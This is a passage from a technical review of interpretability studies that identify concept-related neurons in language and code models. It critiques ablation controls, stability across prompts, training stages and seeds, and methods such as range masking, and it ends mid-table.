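Harada and Hamada set neurons to extreme values instead of removing them. Their models classified questionnaire statements by which of five personality traits they described. To change a model's answer from one trait to another, they set the neurons for the new trait to the 99th percentile of their activations on statements about that trait. They set the neurons for the original trait to the 1st percentile of their activations on statements about other traits. Raising activations is closer to a test of sufficiency than removing neurons is, because it shows whether the neurons can produce the concept when the input does not.

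The effect on the model's internal activity was strong. When Harada and Hamada changed the top 30 percent of neurons in one layer, a probe identified the new trait more than 80 percent of the time for some traits. Most of this effect came from raising the activity of the new trait's neurons. Lowering the activity of the original trait's neurons mostly moved the probe's answer to one of the three other traits. When the answer changed, it changed to the intended trait about one time in five, slightly less than the one in four expected from a random choice among the four remaining traits.

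This success is weak evidence that the model uses the selected neurons. They write to the same residual stream that the probe reads, and Harada and Hamada chose them because their activations separated the same 60 statements. Setting thousands of them to extreme values should therefore change the probe's output even if the model doesn't use them.

The model's own answer was harder to change. The researchers altered the top 30 percent of neurons in the whole model, about 138,000 in Llama 3 8B, and the model named the intended trait at most about half the time. Extraversion was the easiest to produce. Attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced extraversion instead, perhaps because its neurons overlapped more with those for other traits. Changing neurons in a single layer had almost no effect on the answer, although it had easily changed the probe's output. The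 researchers did not test random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shift was due to the ranking. Altering nearly a third of a model's neurons also cannot show that a small group of them carries a trait.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

All the rankings so far in this section use activations, and the experimenters check only afterwards whether the chosen neurons affect the output. Researchers can instead rank neurons by their effect from the start. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* does this for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama 3 8B. It scores each neuron with integrated gradients, a method that raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in steps and adds up the effects on the model's prediction of the next word. For each part of speech, the researchers keep the 100 neurons in each layer that are most often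 among the top 5 percent, then use a chi-squared test to discard neurons that are about equally important for all four.

This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1 percent of the total. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2 percent of cases on average, compared with 3.6 percent for random neurons:

| Original prediction | Changed after removing selected neurons | Changed after removing random neurons |
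|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The model clearly depends on these neurons, but the experiment does not show that their function is grammatical. The researchers chose neurons with a large influence on the next word, whereas most randomly chosen neurons have little. If removing the selected neurons made the model predict punctuation everywhere, every prediction would count as a change in part of speech. The researchers already had a better control in the influential neurons that the chi-squared test rejected because they were not clearly tied to any part of speech (105 of 202 in the last layer). Removing those would show whether influence alone explains the damage. Removing only the verb neurons and checking whether the model still predicts nouns would test specificity directly.

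Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, rank neurons by switching them off one at a time. They average the final-layer activations of 2,000 sentences that express a concept and feed this average into GPT-2 large as if it were a word. For each neuron, they then calculate

E = Σ |log p_off(t) − log p(t)|

where the sum runs over a list of words t related to the concept, and p and p_off are the probabilities of each word with the neuron on and off. They calculate the probabilities as if the neuron's layer were the last, which favours neurons that promote or suppress the listed words directly. Using one average in place of 2,000 separate sentences makes the search about 2,000 times cheaper.

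Removing the ten highest-ranked neurons for hate speech seems more likely to have broken GPT-2 than to have removed its concept of hate. After Kavuri and colleagues removed them, the average probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences was 0.000005, compared with 0.007 after removing the ten neurons with the largest activations. Guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would do better, with a probability of 0.00002. The altered model ranked the correct token between roughly 10,000th and 19,000th in every sentence. A neuron that changes the probability of every word also changes the probability of hateful ones, so it can get a high score on E. The test also lacked neutral sentences for comparison, and its ten sentences came from the same set that the researchers had used to choose the neurons.

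Their experiment on gender has a better design. To find "male" neurons, they subtracted each neuron's effect on feminine words from its effect on masculine ones, and did the reverse for "female" neurons. The model then had to predict a gendered word after a short biography.

| Neurons removed | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 69.2% | 98.6% |
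| 11 male | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 female | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Damage that affected all words equally could not produce these opposite patterns, so the neurons have a specific effect. However, Kavuri and colleagues chose them for their influence on words such as "he" and "she", and removing them may only make those words less likely. The model could still represent the person's gender elsewhere and use it for other purposes.

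They also report that removing the neurons reduces bias. In 561 pairs of sentences about Indian society, the original model preferred the stereotypical sentence 61.3 percent of the time. This fell to 50.3 percent after removing 11 male neurons and 50.1 percent after removing 11 female ones. But a model that chose at random would also score 50 percent, so one would need to check whether the model could still tell sensible sentences from nonsense. Another reason to check is that removing either list had the same effect here, although the two lists had opposite effects on the biographies.

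Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence for specific groups of neurons. They studied MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem had a nearly identical alternative with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored neurons with *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of swapping a neuron's activation without carrying out the swap:

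score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation difference of 10 and a gradient of 0 scores 0, while one with a difference of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 scores 1. Ranking by activation difference alone would put the first neuron far ahead.

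Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative inputs, and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

| Neurons chosen for | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
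|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Below 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This design tests specificity much better than a comparison with random neurons. All the lists come from the same procedure, so the arithmetic neurons are influential in their own domain, yet removing them does little harm to language. The tests also use different tasks from those used to select the neurons, so the effect cannot depend on the details of one set of prompts. For language, the result supports AlKhamissi and colleagues' broader claim that models have specialised units, but not their method of finding them. It differs from the low overlap between language tasks that Hanna and colleagues reported, perhaps because Han and colleagues examined individual neurons and most of their language tasks concerned agreement.

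Some of the separation may come from the choice of tasks. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, including the same operations written in digits and in words, and all nine have numbers as answers. Neurons that promote numbers as the next word could help with many of these tasks without doing arithmetic. Han and colleagues found that similarity between prompts does not fully explain the overlap between lists. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. Language still separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from each other, as one would expect if the groups depend on the ability to solve the problems. But GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the other models, so ability is not the only difference.

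## Repeating the search with new prompts, models and training stages

The removal experiments in the previous section each tested lists from one set of inputs and one finished network. New inputs or an earlier stage of training could have produced a different list. Kryvosheieva and colleagues got similar lists from two halves of their sentence pairs, but any peculiarity of the whole collection would affect both halves.

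### Why the list depends on the prompts

A neuron's score is an average over prompts, so it depends on what else the prompts contain and how often. Two sets of prompts can therefore produce different rankings, each correct for its own set. Suppose neuron A's activation rises by 3 for a loop inside a function and by 0 for a loop anywhere else, while neuron B's rises by 1 for every loop. If 20 percent of the prompts put the loop inside a function, A scores 0.6 and ranks below B, which scores 1. If 60 percent do, A scores 1.8 and ranks above B.

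Repeating the search with one thing changed shows what a list depends on:

| What to change | What the repeat tests |
|---|---|
| Names and wording | Whether incidental details of the prompts affect the list |
| Proportions of surrounding content | Whether the list holds only for one mixture of contexts |
| Dataset | Whether a flaw in the whole collection produced the list |
| Random seed used in training | Whether another network of the same design develops similar neurons |
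| Training stage | How long the list remains accurate |
| Trained weights replaced by random ones | How much of the result comes from the prompts and architecture alone |

A similar result in the last repeat, unlike in the others, counts against the search. If the search works equally well on an untrained network, it has found nothing that the network learned.

### A search with controlled prompts

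Wilam built most of these repeats into a single procedure, the *calibrated concept profile*, and applied it to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 MLP neurons. The concepts are Python constructs, meaning pieces of the language's grammar, such as the for loop, and built-in names, such as "len". The procedure goes as follows:

1. List every construct in the grammar and every built-in name. This gave 206 constructs, and Wilam was able to build prompts for 188.
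2. Measure how often variable names, levels of nesting, nearby statements and other surroundings occur in 253,398 public Python files.
3. Generate prompts with surroundings at those rates. Set A contains the construct in its role. Set B contains the same token out of that role, for example in a comment, a string or a longer name. Set C is ordinary code with no target.
4. Record each neuron's activation at the construct's first token.
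5. Restate each activation a as z = (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the neuron's average and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position.
6. Subtract the average z on set B from the average z on set A. The result is the neuron's score.
7. Generate sets A and B again and repeat the calculation.

A score of 2 means that the construct's role raises the activation by twice the neuron's usual spread, beyond any effect of the token. Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds of position (four classes of token in each of five sections of the prompt) because a neuron's normal range at a keyword can differ from its range at a variable name. The 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores (7,373 neurons) are the construct's *carriers*.

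Each of sets A and B has 720 prompts per draw, made from eight basic code shapes with 90 variations each. The second draw keeps the shapes but changes the names and surroundings. The noise unit is the distance between the two resulting profiles after scaling both to length 1:

d = √[2(1 − cos)]

where cos is the cosine between them. The median cosine was 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of 0.17. Even so, the two lists of carriers typically shared only 84 percent of their neurons, because a small change in score can move a neuron across the cut-off. Two random lists of this size would share 5 percent.

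This noise unit underestimates the total uncertainty because both draws use the same eight shapes. Wilam therefore also resamples the shapes when computing confidence intervals.

### Nine checks on the measurement

Wilam runs nine checks before interpreting any profile. Two compare the real profile with a null, as described in the section on mathematical analysis, and if either fails, the profiles should not be interpreted. The other seven measure how much the results depend on particular choices.

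| Check | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| New draw of prompts | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts | A median of 56 prompts gives a cosine of 0.99 with the full set |
| Prompt length | A median of 2.4% of neurons are sensitive to it, but 49% for "for" and 55% for "with" |
| Mixture of surroundings | Changing it shifts the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Width of intervals | About right for the typical construct, too narrow for 33 of 188 |
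| Nearby code in sets A and B | Not matched for any of the eight constructs tested |
| Null from shuffled labels | Real profile at least 7.2 times as large as the null's 95th percentile |
| Null from two halves of one set | Real profile at least 6.0 times as large as the null's 95th percentile |
| Minimum allowed value of σ | Changing it shifts the profile by at most 0.035 noise units |

Both nulls passed for all 31 constructs on which Wilam could run them. In the mixture check, however, reweighting the same prompts to change the proportions of their surroundings changed the profile by more than one noise unit for 184 of the 188 constructs. High agreement between two draws therefore shows that the result is repeatable for one mixture of code, but a researcher who used another mixture could get a noticeably different ranking.

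The choice of positions used to measure spread also affects which neurons are listed. When Wilam calculated μ and σ over broader kinds of position, the new lists shared a median of 73 to 87 percent of their neurons with the originals, depending on the version. For between 78 and 167 of the 169 constructs compared, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between lists from two draws of prompts. (The other 19 constructs dropped out because the tokenizer did not split their prompts consistently.) Two researchers with identical recordings could therefore name different neurons if they defined ordinary activation differently.

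### One word in two roles

In Python, "for" can begin a loop or appear inside a comprehension, an expression that builds a collection, as in "x + 1 for x in values". The neurons that carry the two roles overlapped by about a quarter, which is five times the overlap expected by chance but well below the 87 percent shared by two draws for the loop. If these neurons all responded to the word in any role, the two sets would overlap more.

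The design may lower the overlap somewhat. For constructs that share a token, about a fifth of the set B prompts on average use the token in its other role, so a neuron that responds to both loops and comprehensions loses part of its score in the subtraction.

The opposite comparison keeps the grammatical role and changes the token. OpenCoder's tokenizer uses separate tokens for an indented "for" and an unindented one, and their embeddings are no more alike than those of a random pair. The carriers of the indented and unindented loops shared 49 percent of their neurons, while the most one could expect was about 84 percent. So neither the token nor the grammatical role alone determines which neurons carry the loop.

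### Untrained networks and saturated probes

Some of this agreement appears even without training. In two copies of OpenCoder with random weights, the median cosine between two draws was still about 0.71, and the lists of carriers shared 28 percent of their neurons. This is probably because sets A and B contain systematically different text before the token, and even random weights turn different text into different activations. The baseline for the trained model's 0.986 is therefore 0.71, not zero. Training changed the size of the profile much more, which was about 6 in the untrained copies and between 49 and 69 in the trained ones.

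Wilam also trained probes to distinguish set A from set B and tested them on prompts built from code shapes the probes had not seen. Their median accuracy on the residual stream was 0.65 for the untrained network, 0.998 at the first checkpoint saved after training began, and 0.999 at the end. Because nearly every construct was close to the maximum, accuracy was no longer useful for detecting differences between constructs or changes during training. Accuracy was also 0.999 for distinguishing the two roles of a token, although their carriers overlap only partly.

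These results are compatible because a probe needs only some direction that distinguishes the two roles. The probes' margin, the distance of test prompts from the decision boundary, did keep changing, but it is one number per construct and doesn't identify neurons.

### Removing the carriers

For 16 constructs, Wilam could identify positions where the grammar largely determines the next token, such as the colon after a loop's header. At those positions, zeroing the carriers raised the loss more than zeroing random sets of the same size, and the difference grew during training:

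| Training tokens | Median extra loss, in nats | 95% interval | Constructs with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

A *nat* is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by a third. The largest effect was on "try", where an extra 5.95 nats made the correct token nearly 400 times less probable. Taken one at a time, however, only 8 of the 16 constructs at the end of training did worse than they did with every one of 320 random sets.

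The carriers clearly affect the model's predictions, but random neurons are a weak control. Wilam found that the for loop's carriers are concentrated among neurons on many other constructs' lists, and such neurons may matter for code in general. Removing another construct's carriers would be a stricter comparison. Measuring the damage at the other construct's positions would show whether the effect is specific to the for loop.

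A list of neurons is not necessarily better because zeroing them does more damage. When Wilam used one μ and σ for all positions, zeroing the resulting carriers raised the final loss by 0.73 nats more than zeroing random sets, compared with 0.40 for the finer version. A likely reason is that the coarser list includes neurons with large activations at a certain kind of position, regardless of the construct, and zeroing large activations does more harm.

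### Limits of the profile

These results come from one model and one programming language, although OpenCoder's training data covered 607 languages. The method can test only constructs named in advance, so it cannot discover an unexpected concept. It examines one token in each short, artificial prompt (median length 55 tokens) and does not cover attention or the residual stream. The study also used public Python files in place of the training data, which OpenCoder's developers did not release.

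A more specific problem is that nearby code was not matched between sets A and B for the eight compound statements, which include "for", "if" and "with". Wilam intended each kind of accompanying construct to be about equally common in both sets, within 15 percentage points, but the largest differences were 19 to 68 points. Some of this is unavoidable, because an "if" statement usually contains a comparison, while a comment with the word "if" does not.

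Wilam corrected the imbalance for two statements, "for" and "with", by giving some prompts more weight, but could not do so for the other six. The correction moved the profile by 2.95 noise units for "for" and 5.50 for "with". The neurons carrying "for" stayed the same within noise. The corrected list for "with" shared only 77 percent of its neurons with the original, so some neurons on the original list may respond to code that tends to accompany "with".

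### Behaviour settles while the neurons change

Neuroscientists use the term *representational drift* when the neurons that carry a representation change but the animal's behaviour doesn't. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for this in OpenCoder, using 35 checkpoints from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, was constant throughout.

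The model's behaviour at positions where the grammar strongly constrains the next token settled early in training. Wilam tracked 24 series of losses at these positions. After 84 billion tokens, or 4 percent of training, 20 of the series stayed flat and 4 rose. The loss on the training data as a whole kept falling, so the model was still learning other things.

The carriers kept changing for all 169 constructs. Lists made from two different draws of prompts differ in 16 percent of their neurons. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, the share of carriers replaced beyond that 16 percent fell from 40 percent to 30 percent over the measured period, so lists from two such checkpoints still differed in almost half of their neurons near the end of training. The 5 percent cut-off does not explain this, because lists of the top 1 percent and the full profiles also kept changing.

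A list of carriers loses much of its value as training continues. Only 14 percent of the carriers found at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. At that point, removing the neurons on the old list raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, and by 0.28 nats less than removing those on the current list. The old carriers may still matter somewhat, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish them from a random set.

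The changes are not completely random. Of the neurons that left a construct's list, 57 percent later returned, compared with 17 percent of other neurons that were off the list at the same time. This suggests that a larger pool of neurons can carry the construct, and that the top 5 percent at any moment is a changing selection from that pool.

Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle, and the first analysis seemed to find 12 constructs whose carriers did so at the same late checkpoint. This result came from the spacing of the checkpoints. Carrier lists from checkpoints closer together are more alike, and the last checkpoints had only close neighbours to compare with. Wilam corrected the rule for detecting settling, then tested it by adding artificial settling to the data. The corrected rule caught about 99 percent of abrupt cases from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens and nearly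 all gradual cases up to 500 billion, but no gradual cases at 1 trillion or later. Gradual settling near the end of training therefore remains possible.

The cause of the drift is uncertain. Wilam favours the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise in training moves the model between them. An existing theory of such noise predicts slower drift for constructs that occur more often, but the data showed no such relationship. In a separate branch of training with a falling learning rate, change slowed for all 169 constructs. The mix of training data changed at the same time, so either the learning rate or the new mix could be responsible.

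A smaller list of neurons, chosen by their effect on the output, might be more stable. Wilam cites work by Yao and colleagues (2026) on subject–verb agreement in Pythia models. In that work, the number of neurons that mattered most for the model's answers fell from 555 to a few dozen, and this smaller set then largely persisted.

### Looking for counterparts in other networks

Comparing lists between separately trained networks is harder, because neuron 500 in one network has no special relationship to neuron 500 in another. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matches by running five GPT-2 networks on the same 100 million tokens. The networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed. For each neuron i in one network, they calculated

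excess correlation = average over the other networks of (r_i − r′_i)

where r_i is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other network, and r′_i is its highest correlation after a random mixing of the neurons in each layer. The subtraction shows whether individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions do.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was slightly above 1 percent in Pythia-160M and about 4 percent in GPT-2 small. Many universal neurons responded to something simple, such as a particular word, a letter, a comma just before the current token or a position in the text. Others responded to a topic such as medicine or a region such as Canada.

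Only the random seed varied, which is close to the best case for finding matches. A neuron on a ranked list therefore usually has no close counterpart, even in a network of the same design. Both networks could still represent the concept through different combinations of neurons.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search at three stages of GPT-2 small's training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 percent at 100,000 steps to 5.7 percent at 300,000, and over 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one stage remained so at the next. The proportion that stayed universal exceeded 90 percent in the last two layers and was lower in the middle ones.

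The result concerns whether a neuron still has some counterpart in another network, so it does not necessarily contradict Wilam's, even though it seems to. A neuron could respond to somewhat different inputs at the later stage, or match a different neuron, and still count as universal. Universal neurons are also a small group with unusually distinct responses, whereas Wilam's lists include 7,373 neurons for each construct, many shared with other constructs.

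Nandan and colleagues also zeroed the universal neurons, which changed the output much more than removing non-universal ones did. They report that, in the control, removing *all* the non-universal neurons changed very little. This is hard to believe, since they make up about 95 percent of the model's neurons, so the researchers may have removed only a smaller sample.

### Comparing constructs instead of neurons

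Another solution is to compare which concepts have distinctive neurons, without matching the neurons themselves. Wilam developed an early version of this method in *CSP-Atlas* (2026), on a small code model with eight layers. Wilam kept the coordinates of the MLP output that were active for a construct in every context tested, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared but wasn't used as that construct. Before the removal step, all 106 constructs and built-in names had at least one such coordinate at each of nine threshold settings, but a coordinate that is active for all code would also count. The headline figure of 62.5 percent concept-specific units for six simple statements comes from just 10 of 16 units in layer 5 at the strictest setting.

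In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Constructs with a high share of concept-specific units in one model tended to have a high share in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for 58 Python constructs and 0.67 for 57 Rust constructs. But the share peaked in different layers, around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

The difference in location may partly come from the method, which used the same threshold for every layer of both models and counted a unit as active if its absolute value exceeded 0.5. Activations differ in scale between layers and models, so this threshold is stricter in some than in others. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every unit passed. The calibrated profile avoids this problem by measuring each neuron against the ordinary spread of its own activations.

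### Expert neurons

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) describe their results in *ExpertLens* as "stable across models and datasets". They study everyday words such as "cat" using the expert units of Suau and colleagues, which are chosen by average precision. In an earlier version of the study, *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), they tested stability by having three language models write sentences about each word, drawing eight random samples from them and searching for experts in GPT-2 with each sample. The lists had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8, meaning that the units shared by two lists made up about 80 percent of all the units found on at least one of them.

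If the lists are equally long, a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 means that each list shares 89 percent of its units with the other, which is close to Wilam's 84 percent for two draws of prompts. The two methods therefore give similar results when only the sample changes.

The lists agreed about equally well whichever model wrote the sentences. This shows that each source gives repeatable lists, but showing that lists from different sources contain the same neurons would require comparing them directly.

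Neurons in different models do not correspond, so stability across models means that the models relate words to each other in similar ways. For each of 1,000 word pairs, Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much the two words' lists of neurons overlapped and compared this with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, while the agreement between people was 0.84. The three models thus arrange the words similarly.

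Lists from successive stages of Pythia's training overlapped little before step 36,000 and increasingly after that. Lists made with a stricter threshold took longer to stabilise. OpenCoder's carriers also changed more slowly as training went on. Pythia's learning rate fell during training, which may have helped its lists to stabilise. The Pythia comparison used only seven stages at very uneven intervals, so it can't show whether the neurons ever stopped changing.

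Networks with random weights usually had no experts, but Pythia had many after a single training step. This difference is hard to explain because one step barely changes a network's weights. Most of these early experts had disappeared by step 512. Their overlaps were not significantly related to human ratings, which is a reason not to treat the number of experts as a measure of what a model has learned.

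### Several meanings of "stable"

The studies can all be right because they repeated the search in different ways and compared different things:

| Study | What changed | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam, calibrated profile | Names and surroundings in the prompts | Neurons on the list | 84% shared |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Sample of sentences | Neurons on the list | Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 |
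| Wilam, drift | Training stage | Neurons on the list | Still changing for all 169 constructs |
| Nandan and colleagues | Training stage | Whether a neuron has a counterpart | Over 80% of universal neurons still do |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Random seed | Activations of single neurons | About 1 to 4% have a close counterpart |
| Wilam, two code models | Model | Which constructs have distinctive units | Rank correlation of about 0.65 |
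| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Model size | Overlaps between words' lists | Similar correlations with human ratings |

The kind of stability that matters depends on how the list will be used. Someone who wants to edit a finished model needs a list that holds up across new prompts, but it doesn't have to match the list from another training run. Someone who monitors a model by watching particular neurons must search again after further training, because the model may rely on different neurons even if its behavior hasn't changed. A list from one network, even a perfectly repeatable one, is not enough to support a general claim about how networks represent a concept.

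## Studies of what else the selected neurons respond to

A search that selects the same neurons every time can still select ones that respond to much more than the concept. To check for this, researchers record the selected neurons on inputs outside the positive and negative sets and see which of these inputs activate them. Gurnee and colleagues found this way that their "social security" and paper-title neurons also fired on unrelated phrases and other kinds of title, respectively.

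The results of these studies depend on the inputs and on which activations the researcher examines. Many studies cover only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but the top 20 in a million tokens are 0.002 percent of the data. Sampling from every level of activation takes more work but gives a more representative view of what the neuron responds to.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

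In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning against relying on strongest examples. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's 768 output units at the marker that opens every input. These units are not MLP neurons.

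The Quora sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly were questions about what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle or a record contract. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear but different explanation of what activates the unit.

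To measure how common this is, two annotators looked at each group of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups for single units and in 14 percent of the groups of random sentences. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. The sample was small, with only 25 groups for single units. The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the groups for random directions, which mix all 768 units, so a clear theme among a unit's top examples is not evidence that the unit is special.

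Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

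Some units did behave consistently. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences by a unit's activation, split them into five equal groups and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 words rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within one collection, 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of unit and word showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.6 percent of the pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four, but that is about 25 times as many as expected if the trends in different collections were unrelated. Testing a neuron on several unrelated collections can thus separate the few associations that hold in all of them from the many that hold in only one.

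### A range of activation instead of a whole neuron

A unit that responds to several concepts might respond to each with a different strength. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose assigning a concept to a range of a unit's activation values. They studied residual-stream coordinates in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, using labelled texts such as news articles on four topics.

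For example, technology articles near the middle of one Llama unit's range were about chips and processors. Those near the top also had business content, such as subscription plans, and those near the bottom touched on sport or world affairs. If business articles generally lie above the technology articles and sports articles lie below them, the unit's AUROC for technology could be close to 0.5 even though its middle range is informative.

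Within each class, the activations roughly followed a bell curve. Depending on the dataset, the cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal one for between 91 and almost 100 percent of the Llama units. This may be partly because the units are residual coordinates. Each is a sum of many contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. An MLP neuron that is usually off has most of its activations near zero, so its activations may not follow a bell curve.

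The range for a concept runs from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the unit's average and standard deviation on inputs with the concept. To remove the concept, Haider and colleagues set an activation to zero only if it falls within this range. How much this spares another concept depends on how far apart the two bell curves are. If they have the same width, the figures are:

| Standardised difference between the concepts | AUROC | Share of the other concept's activations inside the range |
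|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 7% |

A unit with an AUROC of 0.92 would rank high in many searches, but range masking would still remove most of its activations for the other concept.

The researchers altered half of the units in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 and 30 percent of those in Llama. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the concept they wanted to remove and on the other concepts in the same dataset.

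| Model and texts | Target, whole units | Target, ranges | Others, whole units | Others, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The two methods remove the target concept equally well, which is almost guaranteed because the range contains nearly all of the target's activations. Range masking damages the other concepts less, but in Llama it still damages them severely. In BERT, neither method lowered accuracy on the other concepts.

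Range masking also harmed Llama's general language ability less than masking whole units did. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to about 8 when ranges were masked and to about 12 when whole units were. The difference might arise simply because range masking changes fewer activations. Masking equally wide ranges elsewhere would show how much the position of the range matters.

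The researchers ranked units by their activation on the concept without subtracting their activation on anything else, so a unit that is highly active on every input appears on every list. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews shared over 60 percent of their units. Some of this overlap may come from units that don't respond specifically to either kind of review.

### Weakening activations by probability

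The edges of a range are abrupt, and everything inside it gets the same treatment. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, weaken each activation according to the probability that it comes from the target concept:

π(x) = f_target(x) / Σ f_c(x)

x_new = [1 − π(x)] x

Here f_c(x) is the density of activation x on inputs with concept c, and the sum runs over all concepts in the dataset. The method does not change activations that are more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average.

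Suppose a unit's activations average 4 for the target and 2 for one other concept, both with a standard deviation of 1. An activation of 4 has a 0.88 probability of coming from the target, so the method reduces it to 0.48. An activation of 3 is equally likely under both concepts and becomes 1.5. An activation of 2 probably comes from the other concept, so it falls only to 1.76. Range masking would set all three to zero.

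Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods on the hidden-state coordinates of Gemma-2-2B and on the features of sparse autoencoders trained on them. They scored each method by how much more accuracy the target lost than the other concepts did. The results for news topics were as follows, with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features:

| Method | Original units: selective loss | Original units: rise in perplexity | Autoencoder: selective loss | Autoencoder: rise in perplexity |
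|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening by probability | 0.347 | 0.39 | 0.601 | 0.23 |
| Range masking | 0.081 | 1.03 | 0.587 | 0.54 |
| Whole units | 0.096 | 16.91 | 0.602 | 4.76 |

The method performed best on news topics. On the original units, it was less selective than either kind of masking for encyclopedia categories and for types of named entity, such as people and places. But it raised perplexity the least in all 25 combinations of dataset and representation.

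The formula assumes that the listed concepts are equally common and that every input contains one of them. If the target in the example occurred once in 1,000 tokens and the other concept accounted for the rest, an activation of 4 would have less than a 1 percent chance of coming from the target, but the method would still remove 88 percent of that activation. The small rises in perplexity suggest that this does limited harm to the model as a whole, but they don't show that the removed activity came from the target concept.

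The researchers also listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38 percent of the listed units appeared on all four lists in the original model, compared with about 18 percent with an autoencoder of 16,000 features. They also scored how distinct each unit's activations are for different concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for the original units and from 0.45 to 0.71 for the larger autoencoder. A feature also scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so features that fired only a few times could raise the autoencoder's average.

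### Neurons that respond to an absence

All these studies look for concepts that accompany high or distinctive activation, but a neuron may also be active because a concept is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept, in a given context, if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a negative weight from whatever detects the concept and a positive input from something else. For example, a neuron that helps recognise Irish setters could have a positive weight from a detector of setter fur and a negative weight from a detector of spaniel snouts.

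They tested three image networks by pasting small patches into the corner of the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. The table gives the average activation across units.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch from the most activating inputs | Patch from the least activating inputs |
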